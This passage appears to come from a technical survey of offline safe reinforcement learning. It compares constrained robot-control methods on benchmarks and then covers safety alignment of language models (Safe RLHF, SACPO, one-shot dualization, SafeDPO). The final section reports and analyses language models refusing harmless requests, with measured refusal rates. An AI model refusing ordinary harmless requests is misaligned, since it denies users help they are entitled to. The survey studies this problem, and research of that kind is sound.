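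This adjustment relies on feasibility values between $-1$ and 25, which a perfect estimate would not produce. When $h$ is either $-1$ or 25, the exact undiscounted value in a deterministic world is also one or the other. Intermediate values come from discounting, approximation errors and the way the expectile blends safe and unsafe actions. They occurred in half of the states that the hopping robot visited, and they seem to be useful. On a task in which a car drives to a goal, the adjustable standard deviation had a reward of 0.61 and a cost of 0.80. A fixed value of 1 had a reward of 0.62 and a cost of 1.63. A fixed value of 0.1 had a reward of 0.59 and a cost of 1.43, so constant narrowing was not safe either.

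FOCAL stayed within the strict limits on all 26 tasks in its own comparison, which replaced two car tasks with the hopper and the walker:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.33 (0.39) | 0.39 (0.10) | 0.36 (0.25) |
| FOCAL | 0.47 (0.39) | 0.54 (0.17) | 0.35 (0.70) |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on 14 of the 17 robot tasks, with the largest gap on the hopper, where FOCAL earned 0.83 and FISOR 0.14. On the driving tasks, FOCAL earned more on only two of nine, and its cost was also higher. The two methods estimate feasibility in nearly the same way, so much of FISOR's over-caution on the robots probably comes from its weighted cloning and its preference for the safest candidate. FOCAL is also faster, because FISOR's diffusion model refines each action over many passes. A 1,000-step run on the walker took FOCAL 1.4 seconds and FISOR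 about 18.

Neither method guarantees safety at every step. Keswani and colleagues compared the output of FOCAL's feasibility critic with what happened later in each run. On three tasks with violations, the critic had classified the action as feasible at 12% to 26% of the steps that preceded a violation, although later actions may have caused some of these violations. Across five tasks, it also raised false alarms at 9% to 32% of the safe steps, which could cause over-caution.

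### Barrier functions as a safety filter

Feasibility can also serve as a check on a policy that someone has already trained. A control barrier function $B(x)$ is positive or zero in a safe set of states and negative in unsafe ones. It must also be possible to keep $B$ from falling too quickly as the state $x$ approaches the edge of the set. If the system moves according to $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ under a control $u$, the condition is

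$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \kappa\,B(x) \ge 0,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. A safety filter takes the control that the policy proposes and replaces it with the closest one that meets the condition. For a robot at distance $x$ from a wall, with $B(x) = x$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the approach speed may be at most $0.5x$. At 4 meters the filter leaves a proposed speed of 1.5 meters per second alone. At 1 meter it cuts the speed to 0.5. Reward is lost only where the proposed action is too risky.

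Tabbara and Sibai learn such a function from recorded states labeled safe or unsafe, along with a model of the dynamics. Errors could let the filter approve unfamiliar states, so they add a term inspired by conservative Q-learning. This term lowers $B$ at the states that randomly sampled actions are predicted to reach.

In tests on five policies for a swimming robot with a speed limit, the filter reduced the average normalized cost by 60%, from 1.49 to 0.59, while the average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. Without the extra term, the filter raised the average cost to 2.34. But even with the term, BCQ-Lagrangian still exceeded the cost limit, at 1.40, and BEAR-Lagrangian, which was already safe, lost almost half its reward.

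With the filter, a policy cloned from safe data earned 0.45 on the swimmer at a cost of 0.03, while FISOR earned −0.08 at a cost of 0.01. The cloned policy earned 0.43 without the filter, so most of the reward came from cloning. Such a filter can limit how much reward is lost to safety, but it does not optimize reward, and Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee that it keeps the system safe.

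### Low reward and an unused allowance

Critics can fault FISOR for its low rewards and for never using the cost limit. It learns the same policy whether the limit is 5 or 50, whereas O3SRL adjusts its penalty to the limit.

In the opening motor-wear problem, this makes FISOR useless. Every step uses some torque and so has a cost, which makes every state infeasible. With $h$ fixed at 25 everywhere, all actions look equally bad, all weights equal 1, and FISOR imitates the recordings. In the invented figures, this gives a cost of 40, above the limit of 30. A graded $h$ would let FISOR reduce the highest torque, but FISOR would still ignore reward.

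*Beyond Hard Constraints* extends reachability to positive limits. It learns the lowest possible future cost of each action and permits the action if that cost fits within the remaining budget. In a random environment, the budget also depends on luck. In the earlier weather example, with an average limit of 30, a robot would get a budget of 38 on the hard route and 28 on the easy route. Going fast on the hard route costs 50, so the method would still forbid it, although the average limit allows it. The researchers acknowledge that their rule can be stricter than the original limit when outcomes are random.

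FISOR can be defended on the grounds that zero violations is the right goal in some uses. Zheng and colleagues have in mind industrial control and autonomous driving, where a single violation can be a disaster. When the cost limit is zero, FISOR's low cost is not a sign of over-caution, and the fair comparison is with the best policy that avoids all violations.

FISOR falls short of that standard too. On 10 tasks FOCAL had a cost of zero to two decimal places, and on eight of them it earned more than FISOR, including the hopper. MoViL's results point the same way. It clones recordings with high reward and low cost, and overrides the cloned action when its feasibility estimate rejects it. Under a limit of 10, it earned more than FISOR on 16 of 17 tasks, with a lower average cost in both simulators:

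| Method | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.43 (0.17) | 0.40 (0.38) |
| MoViL | 0.56 (0.04) | 0.58 (0.03) |

Despite its good safety record, FISOR also often missed its own target of zero cost. In the original tests, its average cost was above zero on 19 of the 26 tasks and was about 8 per run on one car task. Some of those runs may have started in states where a violation was unavoidable. In the MoViL comparison, which allowed a cost of up to 10, FISOR's cost on one driving task was 1.26 times the limit.

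## Can the level of caution be chosen when the policy is deployed?

An owner can choose the level of caution at deployment if the policy takes the cost limit as an input, but some of these policies exceed the limit they are given. FISOR has no such setting because it always aims for zero cost, and a method with a Lagrange multiplier needs a new training run for each limit. A policy trained for a strict limit therefore remains over-cautious after the owner relaxes the limit, and earns less reward than the new limit allows.

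### One limit per training run

A multiplier method compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit throughout training, and the finished policy does not take that limit as an input. In the two-gait example, training with a limit of 30 produces a policy that uses the fast gait on 25% of runs and earns 1,500. If the owner later raises the limit to 40, the policy still earns 1,500, although using the fast gait on half the runs would earn 2,000. If the owner lowers the limit to 24, the policy exceeds it by 6.

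Saving the multiplier doesn't help, because its correct value here is 50 for every limit between 20 and 60. At that value the two gaits score the same, so the multiplier doesn't determine how often to use each. Hu and colleagues add that changing the limit afterwards destabilizes the multiplier and can make the optimization diverge.

Conditioning gives the policy an extra input $\kappa$, the cost it may still incur, so that it learns $\pi(a \mid s, \kappa)$. Training then has to cover many values of $\kappa$. The recorded runs provide these because their total costs range from 20 to 60.

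### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, conditions on both reward and cost. A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts what comes next. CDT's sequence has four items per time step: the reward still to come, the cost still to come, the state and the action. The two totals are

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i, \qquad \hat c_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} c_i,$$

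and anyone can compute them from a complete recorded run. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent part of the sequence. It needs no critic, no Bellman equation and no multiplier.

At deployment, the operator enters a target reward and a target cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward the robot earned from the target reward and the cost it incurred from the target cost. If the target cost is 30 and the first step incurs a cost of 0.4, the target cost becomes 29.6.

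An operator may ask for something impossible, such as a reward of 3,000 at a cost of 30 in the gait example. CDT prepares for this by adding relabeled runs to the training data. It draws a cost $\kappa$ and a reward $\rho$ that is too high for that cost. It then finds the recorded run $\tau^*$ with the highest reward $R(\tau^*)$ among those whose cost $C(\tau^*)$ is at most $\kappa$, and shifts that run's totals:

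$$\hat r'_t = \hat r^*_t + \rho - R(\tau^*), \qquad \hat c'_t = \hat c^*_t + \kappa - C(\tau^*).$$

Here, adding 2,000 to the gentle run's reward totals and 10 to its cost totals makes its labels begin with the impossible request. The network learns to answer such requests with the best recorded run within the cost limit. This puts cost ahead of reward, but it can be over-cautious, since choosing between the gaits at random would earn more reward within the same limit.

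CDT's early scores on the benchmark, averaged over three cost limits, were promising. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CDT earned more reward on average than safe cloning in all three simulators. It exceeded the limit on 17 of 38 tasks, compared with 30 for BCQ-Lagrangian. But under a strict limit of 10 in Safety-Gymnasium, Hu and colleagues measured its average cost at 2.73 times the limit.

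### Why imitation alone falls short

Requesting a low cost works only if the recorded actions caused the low costs. If a careless robot happened to meet no hazards in some recorded runs, CDT learns to respond to low-cost requests with careless actions, which may incur high costs in later runs. In Hu and colleagues' tests, CDT exceeded the cost limit on 14 of the 16 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with hazards or boundaries but on none of the five with a speed limit. This may be partly because a robot's speed depends mostly on its own actions, so luck has less effect on the recorded costs.

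Hu and colleagues cite a bound that shows how much randomness matters. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, a run has $H$ steps, a share $\alpha$ of recorded runs achieves the target, and each step departs from its expected outcome with probability $\epsilon$. Imitation with a reward target then loses at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+3\right)H^2.$$

With 1,000 steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound is below the largest possible reward only if $\epsilon$ is less than about one in 13,000.

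Imitation is also poor at stitching. In the earlier example of strides and landings, a fast stride followed by a gentle landing would earn 2.5 at zero cost. But in the data, the fast stride appears only with a remaining reward of 3 and a remaining cost of 1, and the gentle stride only with 1.5 and 0, so requesting zero cost favors the gentle stride. A cost critic can do better because, once it has learned that a gentle landing has zero cost, its Bellman update also assigns zero cost to a fast stride that ends in one.

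One workaround is to enter a target below the real limit. Su and colleagues tested targets from 70% to 100% of the limit. On a task in which a car drives in a circle, the 70% target cut the normalized cost from 0.90 to 0.61 and the reward only from 0.72 to 0.71. On a driving task of medium difficulty, it cut the cost only from 1.92 to 1.85, leaving the policy far over the limit.

### Adding critics to the transformer

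Hu and colleagues' Q-learning Penalized Transformer, or QPT (September 2026), keeps CDT's inputs and relabeled runs but adds a reward critic and a cost critic. The transformer minimizes

$$L_{\text{imitation}} - \alpha_1\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r] + \alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c],$$

where each weight is a chosen constant divided by the average size of that critic's estimates. The critics can favor an action because of what could follow it, and not only because of how the recorded run ended, which is what stitching requires.

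QPT uses the critics again when the robot runs. It creates 50 versions of the request by adding random noise to the target reward while keeping the target cost the same, and the transformer proposes an action for each. QPT discards the actions whose estimated future cost exceeds the remaining allowance and executes whichever of the rest has the highest estimated reward.

An ablation on the hopper shows what each part contributes:

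| Version | Reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.04 | 1.49 |
| With relabeled runs | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| With relabeled runs and reward critic in training | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With relabeled runs and cost critic in training | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| With relabeled runs and both critics in training | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Full method, with critics also choosing actions | 0.88 | 0.45 |

Using only the cost critic made the policy very over-cautious. Using the critics to choose actions but not in training raised the reward only from 0.54 to 0.56, probably because a transformer trained only to imitate produces few better actions to choose from.

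Under a limit of 10, QPT was safe on all 38 benchmark tasks:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe data | 0.36 (0.74) | 0.58 (0.44) | 0.36 (0.13) |
| CDT | 0.51 (2.73) | 0.61 (0.95) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| QPT | 0.42 (0.69) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.71 (0.84) |

QPT was still over-cautious on at least four tasks, where safe cloning earned more while staying within the limit. The gap was largest on the harder task in which a car presses buttons, where QPT earned −0.33 and safe cloning earned −0.01.

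The perfect safety record is probably due partly to how Hu and colleagues chose which configurations to report, because their selection favored safe ones. QPT's normalized cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 tasks, and some of those might exceed the limit in new test runs. The cost critic's design offers little protection against this, because its training target uses the lower of two cost estimates, a choice that is cautious for reward but optimistic for cost.

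Hu and colleagues also prove that QPT improves on plain imitation, but they assume that the critics make the best action more likely at every step, which is most of what they need to prove.

Hu and colleagues changed the target cost without retraining and found that both QPT and CDT earned more reward when the target was higher. On two button-pressing tasks, CDT earned more reward than QPT but exceeded the cost limit.

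### Treating the cost target as a limit

Su and colleagues attribute CDT's violations to the way it treats reward and cost as the same kind of target. A policy should reach its reward target but only has to stay under its cost limit, so a run with a cost of 5 is acceptable under a limit of 30. CDT nevertheless uses that run to learn how to respond to a request for a cost of 5. If few recorded runs have a cost of about 30, the network has little data from which to learn how to respond to a request for 30.

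Their method, boundary-to-region supervision (B2R), deletes every run that exceeds the limit $\kappa$ and shifts the cost totals of the remaining runs so that they all start at the limit:

$$\hat c'_t = \hat c_t + \kappa - C(\tau).$$

With a limit of 30, the gentle run's cost totals go from 30 down to 10 instead of from 20 down to 0. CDT's relabeling shifts cost totals this way only for the best run at a given cost, and it also inflates that run's reward totals. B2R shifts them for every safe run and leaves the reward totals unchanged, so the network can still distinguish high-reward runs from low-reward ones.

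Averaged over three limits, B2R was safe on 35 of the 38 tasks. In an ablation on nine tasks, removing the shift raised costs on nearly all of them, with frequent violations. The safety proof establishes a weaker result than the theorem states. It assumes that the predicted cost is below the limit $\kappa$ by half of some margin $\delta$, but shows only that the actual cost is probably below $\kappa + \delta/2$, not below $\kappa$.

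B2R gives up an adjustable limit to gain reliability, since its main version must be retrained for each limit. It also discards unsafe runs that might contain useful segments, and it needs enough safe runs to learn from. With only 5% of the safe runs, its normalized cost rose from 0.59 to 2.50 on a task in which a ball rolls in a circle.

Su and colleagues trained one policy for several limits by combining data relabeled for limits of 10, 20 and 40. On the ball task, its actual cost was about 9, 15 and 16 at the three limits, and its reward rose from 0.68 to 0.73. On an easy driving task, it exceeded the limit of 20 by 12%, compared with 8% for a policy trained for that limit alone. These tests covered only limits used in training.

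### Critics that take the limit as an input

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) conditions both the critics and the policy on the remaining budget $\kappa$. The method, CCAC, learns $Q_r(s,a \mid \kappa)$ and $Q_c(s,a \mid \kappa)$, and replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a network that outputs a multiplier $\lambda(\kappa)$ for each budget.

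CCAC labels every recorded step with the cost still to come in that run. A step with a cost of 25 still to come is unacceptable under a budget of 10 but acceptable under a budget of 30. A classifier learns this distinction and also labels additional states and actions generated by a variational autoencoder. The cost critic then raises its estimates for the unacceptable ones, much as CPQ does for unfamiliar actions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this also inflates the estimated cost of acceptable actions near the boundary, but report no noticeable loss of performance.

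Their most demanding test used limits lower than the cost of any recorded run. They deleted every run below a chosen cost, retrained the methods, and set the limit at half that cost. Every run in the remaining data therefore had a normalized cost of at least 2. In the averages over nine tasks below, the reward scale is based only on runs within the limit, so these rewards are not comparable with the other benchmark scores:

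| Method | Reward | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| CDT | 0.91 | 2.41 |
| FISOR | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 1.09 | 20.44 |

CDT's average cost was close to that of the lowest-cost runs left in the data, as expected from imitation. CCAC's was about an eighth of that, so it must have combined low-cost segments or generalized beyond the recorded behavior. FISOR was just as safe as CCAC, but its reward was about half as high. With the full dataset, CCAC had a reward of 0.91 and a cost of 0.39, so removing all the safe runs reduced its reward only slightly.

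Guo and colleagues also doubled the budget halfway through a run. Budgets in the training data only shrink as costs accumulate, so no method had been trained on an increase. CCAC adapted, staying safe and keeping its reward, while the other methods broke the limit or lost a lot of reward.

Constraint-adaptive policy switching, or CAPS (2025), trains several policies in advance and switches among them at deployment. With a cost limit of 10, Hu and colleagues measured an average reward of 0.28 in Safety-Gymnasium, where the average cost was 1.27 times the limit, and 0.51 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where it was 0.72 times the limit. In driving, CAPS was safe but its average reward was only 0.20, and it earned less reward than safe cloning on seven of the nine tasks.

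Setting the same budget for every run is stricter than limiting average cost because, as in the weather example, it rules out high-cost runs that the average limit allows. QPT and CCAC can therefore be over-cautious even with accurate critics, unless the owner varies the budget from run to run.

### Changing the data or the choice of actions

Other researchers keep one training run per limit, or ignore the limit altogether, and try to reduce the influence of bad data. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sort whole runs into two groups. The desirable group holds the safe runs with the highest rewards. The undesirable group holds all unsafe runs and the safe runs with the lowest rewards. Their method, TraC, gives each run the score

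$$\psi(\tau,\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a policy cloned from all the data. It then trains $\pi$ so that the score predicts which group a run belongs to. The unsafe runs remain useful as examples of what to avoid.

*OASIS*, by Yao, Cen and colleagues, replaces the dataset instead. It trains a diffusion model to generate short sequences of states for a requested reward and cost. Other learned models fill in the actions, rewards and costs, and BCQ-Lagrangian then trains a policy on the generated data. The policy still stays close to its data, but the data now contain safer behavior.

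This comparison is unusually informative because the learning algorithm is the same with and without the generated data. On six tasks with few safe recordings and a cost limit of 20, BCQ-Lagrangian's average cost was 3.2 times the limit with the original data and 0.53 times the limit with the generated data. The average reward fell from 0.78 to 0.55. The result supports the 2021 argument that staying close to unsafe data causes violations, although the generated data also changed what the critics learned.

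OASIS was sometimes over-cautious. On a task that requires a car to drive fast, it earned a reward of 0.85, while CDT, trained on the original data, earned 0.96 and stayed within the cost limit. OASIS did much worse in Hu and colleagues' tests. It earned −0.02 in driving, less than the worst recorded run, and its average cost exceeded the limit in both robot simulators.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, a framework that restricts the choice of actions. LSPC first trains a variational autoencoder to imitate recorded actions, weighting each one by $\exp\big(\lambda(V_c - Q_c)\big)$, where $V_c$ is the state's estimated future cost and $\lambda$ is a fixed setting. Latent codes near zero then decode into typical low-cost actions. A second network searches for the code with the highest estimated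 reward, but only between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

The three-action example shows how this can be over-cautious. With $\lambda = 3$, the first step reduces the costly action's share from 45% to 4% and gives the rare action 9%. If the plain action's codes fill the center, the second step may never find the rare action, even though it is safe and earns more reward.

Scores for these methods under the benchmark's three limits are below. The LSPC average for Safety-Gymnasium covers only 11 of its 21 tasks:

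| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 (1.06) | 0.68 (1.04) | 0.42 (0.80) |
| B2R | 0.42 (0.73) | 0.62 (0.50) | 0.72 (0.62) |
| TraC | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.61 (0.52) | 0.53 (0.55) |
| LSPC, cautious policy | 0.32 (0.32) | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.67 (0.17) |
| LSPC, reward-seeking policy | 0.40 (0.27) | 0.54 (0.20) | 0.72 (0.29) |

TraC's driving score is in doubt because Su and colleagues report a score of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05 for the same tasks. For LSPC, searching for reward inside the restricted range raised average reward in all three simulators and kept average cost far below the limit.

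LSPC's range $\epsilon$ adjusts the level of caution but has no fixed relation to cost, so an owner who can tolerate a cost of 40 does not know which $\epsilon$ to pick. At a given $\epsilon$, the policy is the same whether the limit is 10 or 40. In the task where an ant-shaped robot runs, LSPC earned a reward of 0.44 at a cost of 0.45 times the limit, while CDT earned 0.72 at 0.91 times the limit.

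### Where the divergence penalty went

None of these methods lets the policy move freely away from the data. CDT has no divergence term, but a perfect imitator reproduces the recorded actions among runs with the requested totals. By Bayes' rule, its policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s,\hat r,\hat c) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\hat r,\hat c \mid s,a)}{P(\hat r,\hat c \mid s)}.$$

As in the solution for a KL penalty, each action's share of the data is multiplied by a factor. Here the factor is how much more likely the requested outcome becomes after that action.

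This can be much less restrictive than a KL penalty. In the three-action example, a request for a reward of 2.5 at no cost selects the rare action every time, although that action makes up only 5% of the data. When outcomes are random, however, how often each action appears in the data matters again. If the plain action, which is ten times as common, also earns 2.5 in one case out of ten, the same request selects the two actions equally often.

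LSPC's exponential weights are those of a KL penalty with weight $1/\lambda$, although Koirala and colleagues argue that its autoencoder makes an explicit divergence limit unnecessary. TraC measures its scores against a cloned reference policy, and its training objective levels off as the policy moves away from that reference. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discount, making each of ten actions twice as likely as under the reference already gives a desirable run a predicted probability of 99.9%, so making them even more likely barely improves the objective.

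CCAC has no imitation loss, but Guo and colleagues argue that its inflated cost estimates have a similar effect to an $f$-divergence penalty. QPT explicitly uses an imitation loss as a regularizer, with a fixed weight.

Two experiments suggest that some such restraint is necessary. When Hu and colleagues doubled the weight on QPT's reward critic from 1 to 2, which made the imitation loss relatively weaker, the hopper's reward fell sharply. When Gong and colleagues skipped the pretraining of TraC's reference policy, the average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Without pretraining, the policy may also have lacked a good starting point, so the missing restraint may not account for the whole drop in reward.

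B2R and CDT differ from the combined method mainly in which data the policy stays close to. B2R imitates only runs within the limit, and CDT imitates runs whose totals match the request, so adding more unsafe runs to the dataset conflicts much less with the cost limit. But both methods evaluate an action by the total cost of the run it came from, so they can reject a safe and rewarding action because of costs incurred later in that run.

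## Does the same trade-off appear when language models are trained to be helpful and harmless?

The trade-off does appear. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared language models trained in seven ways. The only model that never gave a harmful response in the test also refused 12.4% of harmless requests. Three others refused only 1% to 3% of harmless requests but gave harmful responses to about 15% of dangerous ones. Refusing a harmless request is a clear case of over-caution, because a helpful answer would have had no cost. The cause is harder to establish, because such refusals can come from errors in judging harm, the weight on cost, or the penalty for departing from the original model.

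### The same objective for text

A language model is a policy whose state is a prompt $x$ and whose action is a whole response $y$. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores helpfulness and a cost model $c(x,y)$ scores harm. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training, takes the place of the behavior policy. The usual problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le l,$$

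where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. Since the penalty has a fixed weight, the cost limit is within reach whenever a safe response is available, and a refusal nearly always is.

The earlier three-action example applies here if the plain action is a refusal, the costly action is a detailed but harmful answer, and the rare action is a careful answer that is both helpful and harmless. With the cost limit of 0.1, the closed-form KL solution refuses 30% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$, 62% when $\beta = 1$ and 74% when $\beta = 2$. If the scores are accurate, a stronger KL penalty therefore causes more refusals.

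Parts of the problem are easier for language models than for robots. Each response counts as one decision, so errors can't build up through a Bellman equation. Researchers can also draw as many responses as they like from the reference model and compute their exact probabilities, whereas they have to estimate a robot's behavior policy from recordings. Staying close to the reference model is useful in itself, because that model already writes fluently. The cost is harder to measure, however, because harm depends on the judgments of people, who often disagree, while a sensor can measure a robot's torque.

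### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that a learned reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier to this method. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

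The reward model learns only from rankings, but the cost model also needs the safe and unsafe labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_w)-c(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the first term unchanged, so rankings alone cannot show which responses exceed a limit. The other two terms fix the boundary at zero. In the first round, the cost model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly and classified 96% of responses correctly, but its classification accuracy fell to about 85% in later rounds.

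Safe RLHF is only partly offline. In each round, the reward and cost models learn from a fixed set of comparisons, but the language model writes new responses throughout training, which the two models score. Between rounds, annotators label responses from the latest model, and researchers write prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. This can correct errors that a fixed dataset would leave in place.

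Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the final model's Elo score, a rating based on those comparisons, was 364 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and about 80% on harmlessness.

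They also tried replacing the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more hurt helpfulness, weights of 0.5 or less hurt safety, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, the right fixed weight should do just as well, because the KL-penalized problem has a single best policy for each weight. The right weight may not have been among the seven, or adjusting the multiplier during training may have made training easier. However, adjusting it can leave the last model short of the optimum, as in the robot tasks. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update that damps the oscillations.

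Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, and its cost scores can be negative, unlike the costs in the robot tasks. Nine responses that score $-2$ and one that scores $+15$ average $-0.3$, which meets a limit of zero although one response is very harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and propose a stricter safety measure to prevent it. An average limit can also encourage over-caution. If a refusal scores lower than an equally harmless answer, refusing harmless requests lowers the average, which allows more harm in other responses.

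### Stepwise alignment

Fully offline methods avoid sampling from the model during training by using the closed-form KL solution. Write $z(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is how many times likelier a response is under the trained model than under the reference model. Rearranging the solution for a single reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log z(y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

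When an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly, without a reward model, by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log z(y_w) - \beta\log z(y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is now the response that the annotator preferred.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a cost limit. Since $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta} = e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$, two steps are enough to reach the best constrained policy, though this factorization works only for KL. The paper's method, SACPO, trains the model for helpfulness with KL weight $\beta$, then uses the result as the reference model for safety training with KL weight $\beta/\lambda$. In the three-action example with $\beta = 1$, the helpfulness step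 raises the share of harmful answers to 82%, and a safety step with $\lambda = 3.7$ lowers it to 10%.

For SACPO, the researchers trained models with different values of $\beta/\lambda$ and compared them afterwards. They did not search for the multiplier during training because they considered evaluations at that stage too noisy to guide the updates. P-SACPO, a variant that needs less computation, trains one very cautious model and averages its weights with those of the helpful one.

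GPT-4 rated SACPO models as both more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF's. The tests used 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for safety. Using separate prompts matters because GPT-4 tended to rate safe responses to dangerous prompts as helpful, so measuring helpfulness on those prompts would have hidden over-caution.

The theory also shows a danger of weak KL penalties. The bounds on lost reward and on violation both contain a factor that grows exponentially with the estimation error divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a combined error of 0.5, that factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

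### One-shot dualization

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, compute the multiplier before training the model. Substituting the closed-form policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-l)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

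The function is convex, and if the cost limit has any effect, the policy's expected cost equals the limit at the function's minimum. The researchers estimate the function entirely from scored samples of the reference model, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then train the model once, with the score $r - \lambda c$. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the computed multiplier was too high, especially for strict limits. A small sample probably misses some of the safest responses, so meeting the limit with the rest requires a larger penalty.

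MoCAN, the version with explicit score models, allowed good predictions of how safe the trained models would be. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 2, the predicted change in average safety score, relative to the reference model, rose from $-1.42$ to 5.39. Six of eight predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured value, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. However, the same cost model was used for both training and grading. When Kim, Kim and colleagues retrained MoCAN and graded it with a different cost model, the share of harmless responses was only 40.5% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 49.75% at $\lambda = 2$. The method can evidently meet its limit under one cost model and still produce many responses that are rated harmful under another.

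PECAN, the version for human comparisons without score models, shows how the cost weight affects helpfulness. On a scale where Kim, Kim and colleagues' reference model scores 0 and a model trained only for helpfulness scores 10, their tests gave these results:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| PECAN, $\lambda = 0.15$ | 5.35 | 48.4% |
| PECAN, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.85 | 87.9% |
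| PECAN, $\lambda = 3.2$ | 0.61 | 90.6% |
| SafeDPO | 4.86 | 97.2% |

At the two higher weights, PECAN was both less helpful and less safe than SafeDPO, which suggests that its loss of helpfulness was unnecessary. The methods started from different reference models, which may explain part of the gap.

### SafeDPO

SafeDPO replaces the limit on average cost with a ban on every unsafe response. In the closed-form solution, this amounts to giving unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, so their probability is zero. The method needs no multiplier or score models, only comparisons of helpfulness and a safe or unsafe label for each response. It changes the comparisons as follows and then applies DPO:

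- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the safe one becomes the preferred response.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Reversing pairs works much better than deleting them. A model trained only on pairs whose preferred response was already safe gave harmless responses 50.5% of the time. SafeDPO, which reverses pairs, reached 97.2%, although an extra safety margin contributed to this. Unsafe data were worth keeping as examples of what to avoid, just as they were worth keeping for the robots.

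Kim, Kim and colleagues subtract the safety margin $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss whenever a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. They used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 10$, so the term inside $\sigma$ reaches zero only when the ratio of the safe response's probability to the unsafe one's is $e^{100}$ times what it was under the reference model. They prove that the margin does not change the ideal solution, which gives unsafe responses zero probability anyway. Real training stops well short of that solution, so the margin can still change the model, and a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. *BSO* (2026), which develops a successor that matches probability ratios, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Identity preference optimization is another way to stop probability ratios from growing without bound, and *Suan* (2026) describes it as a way to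 reduce overfitting to the comparisons.

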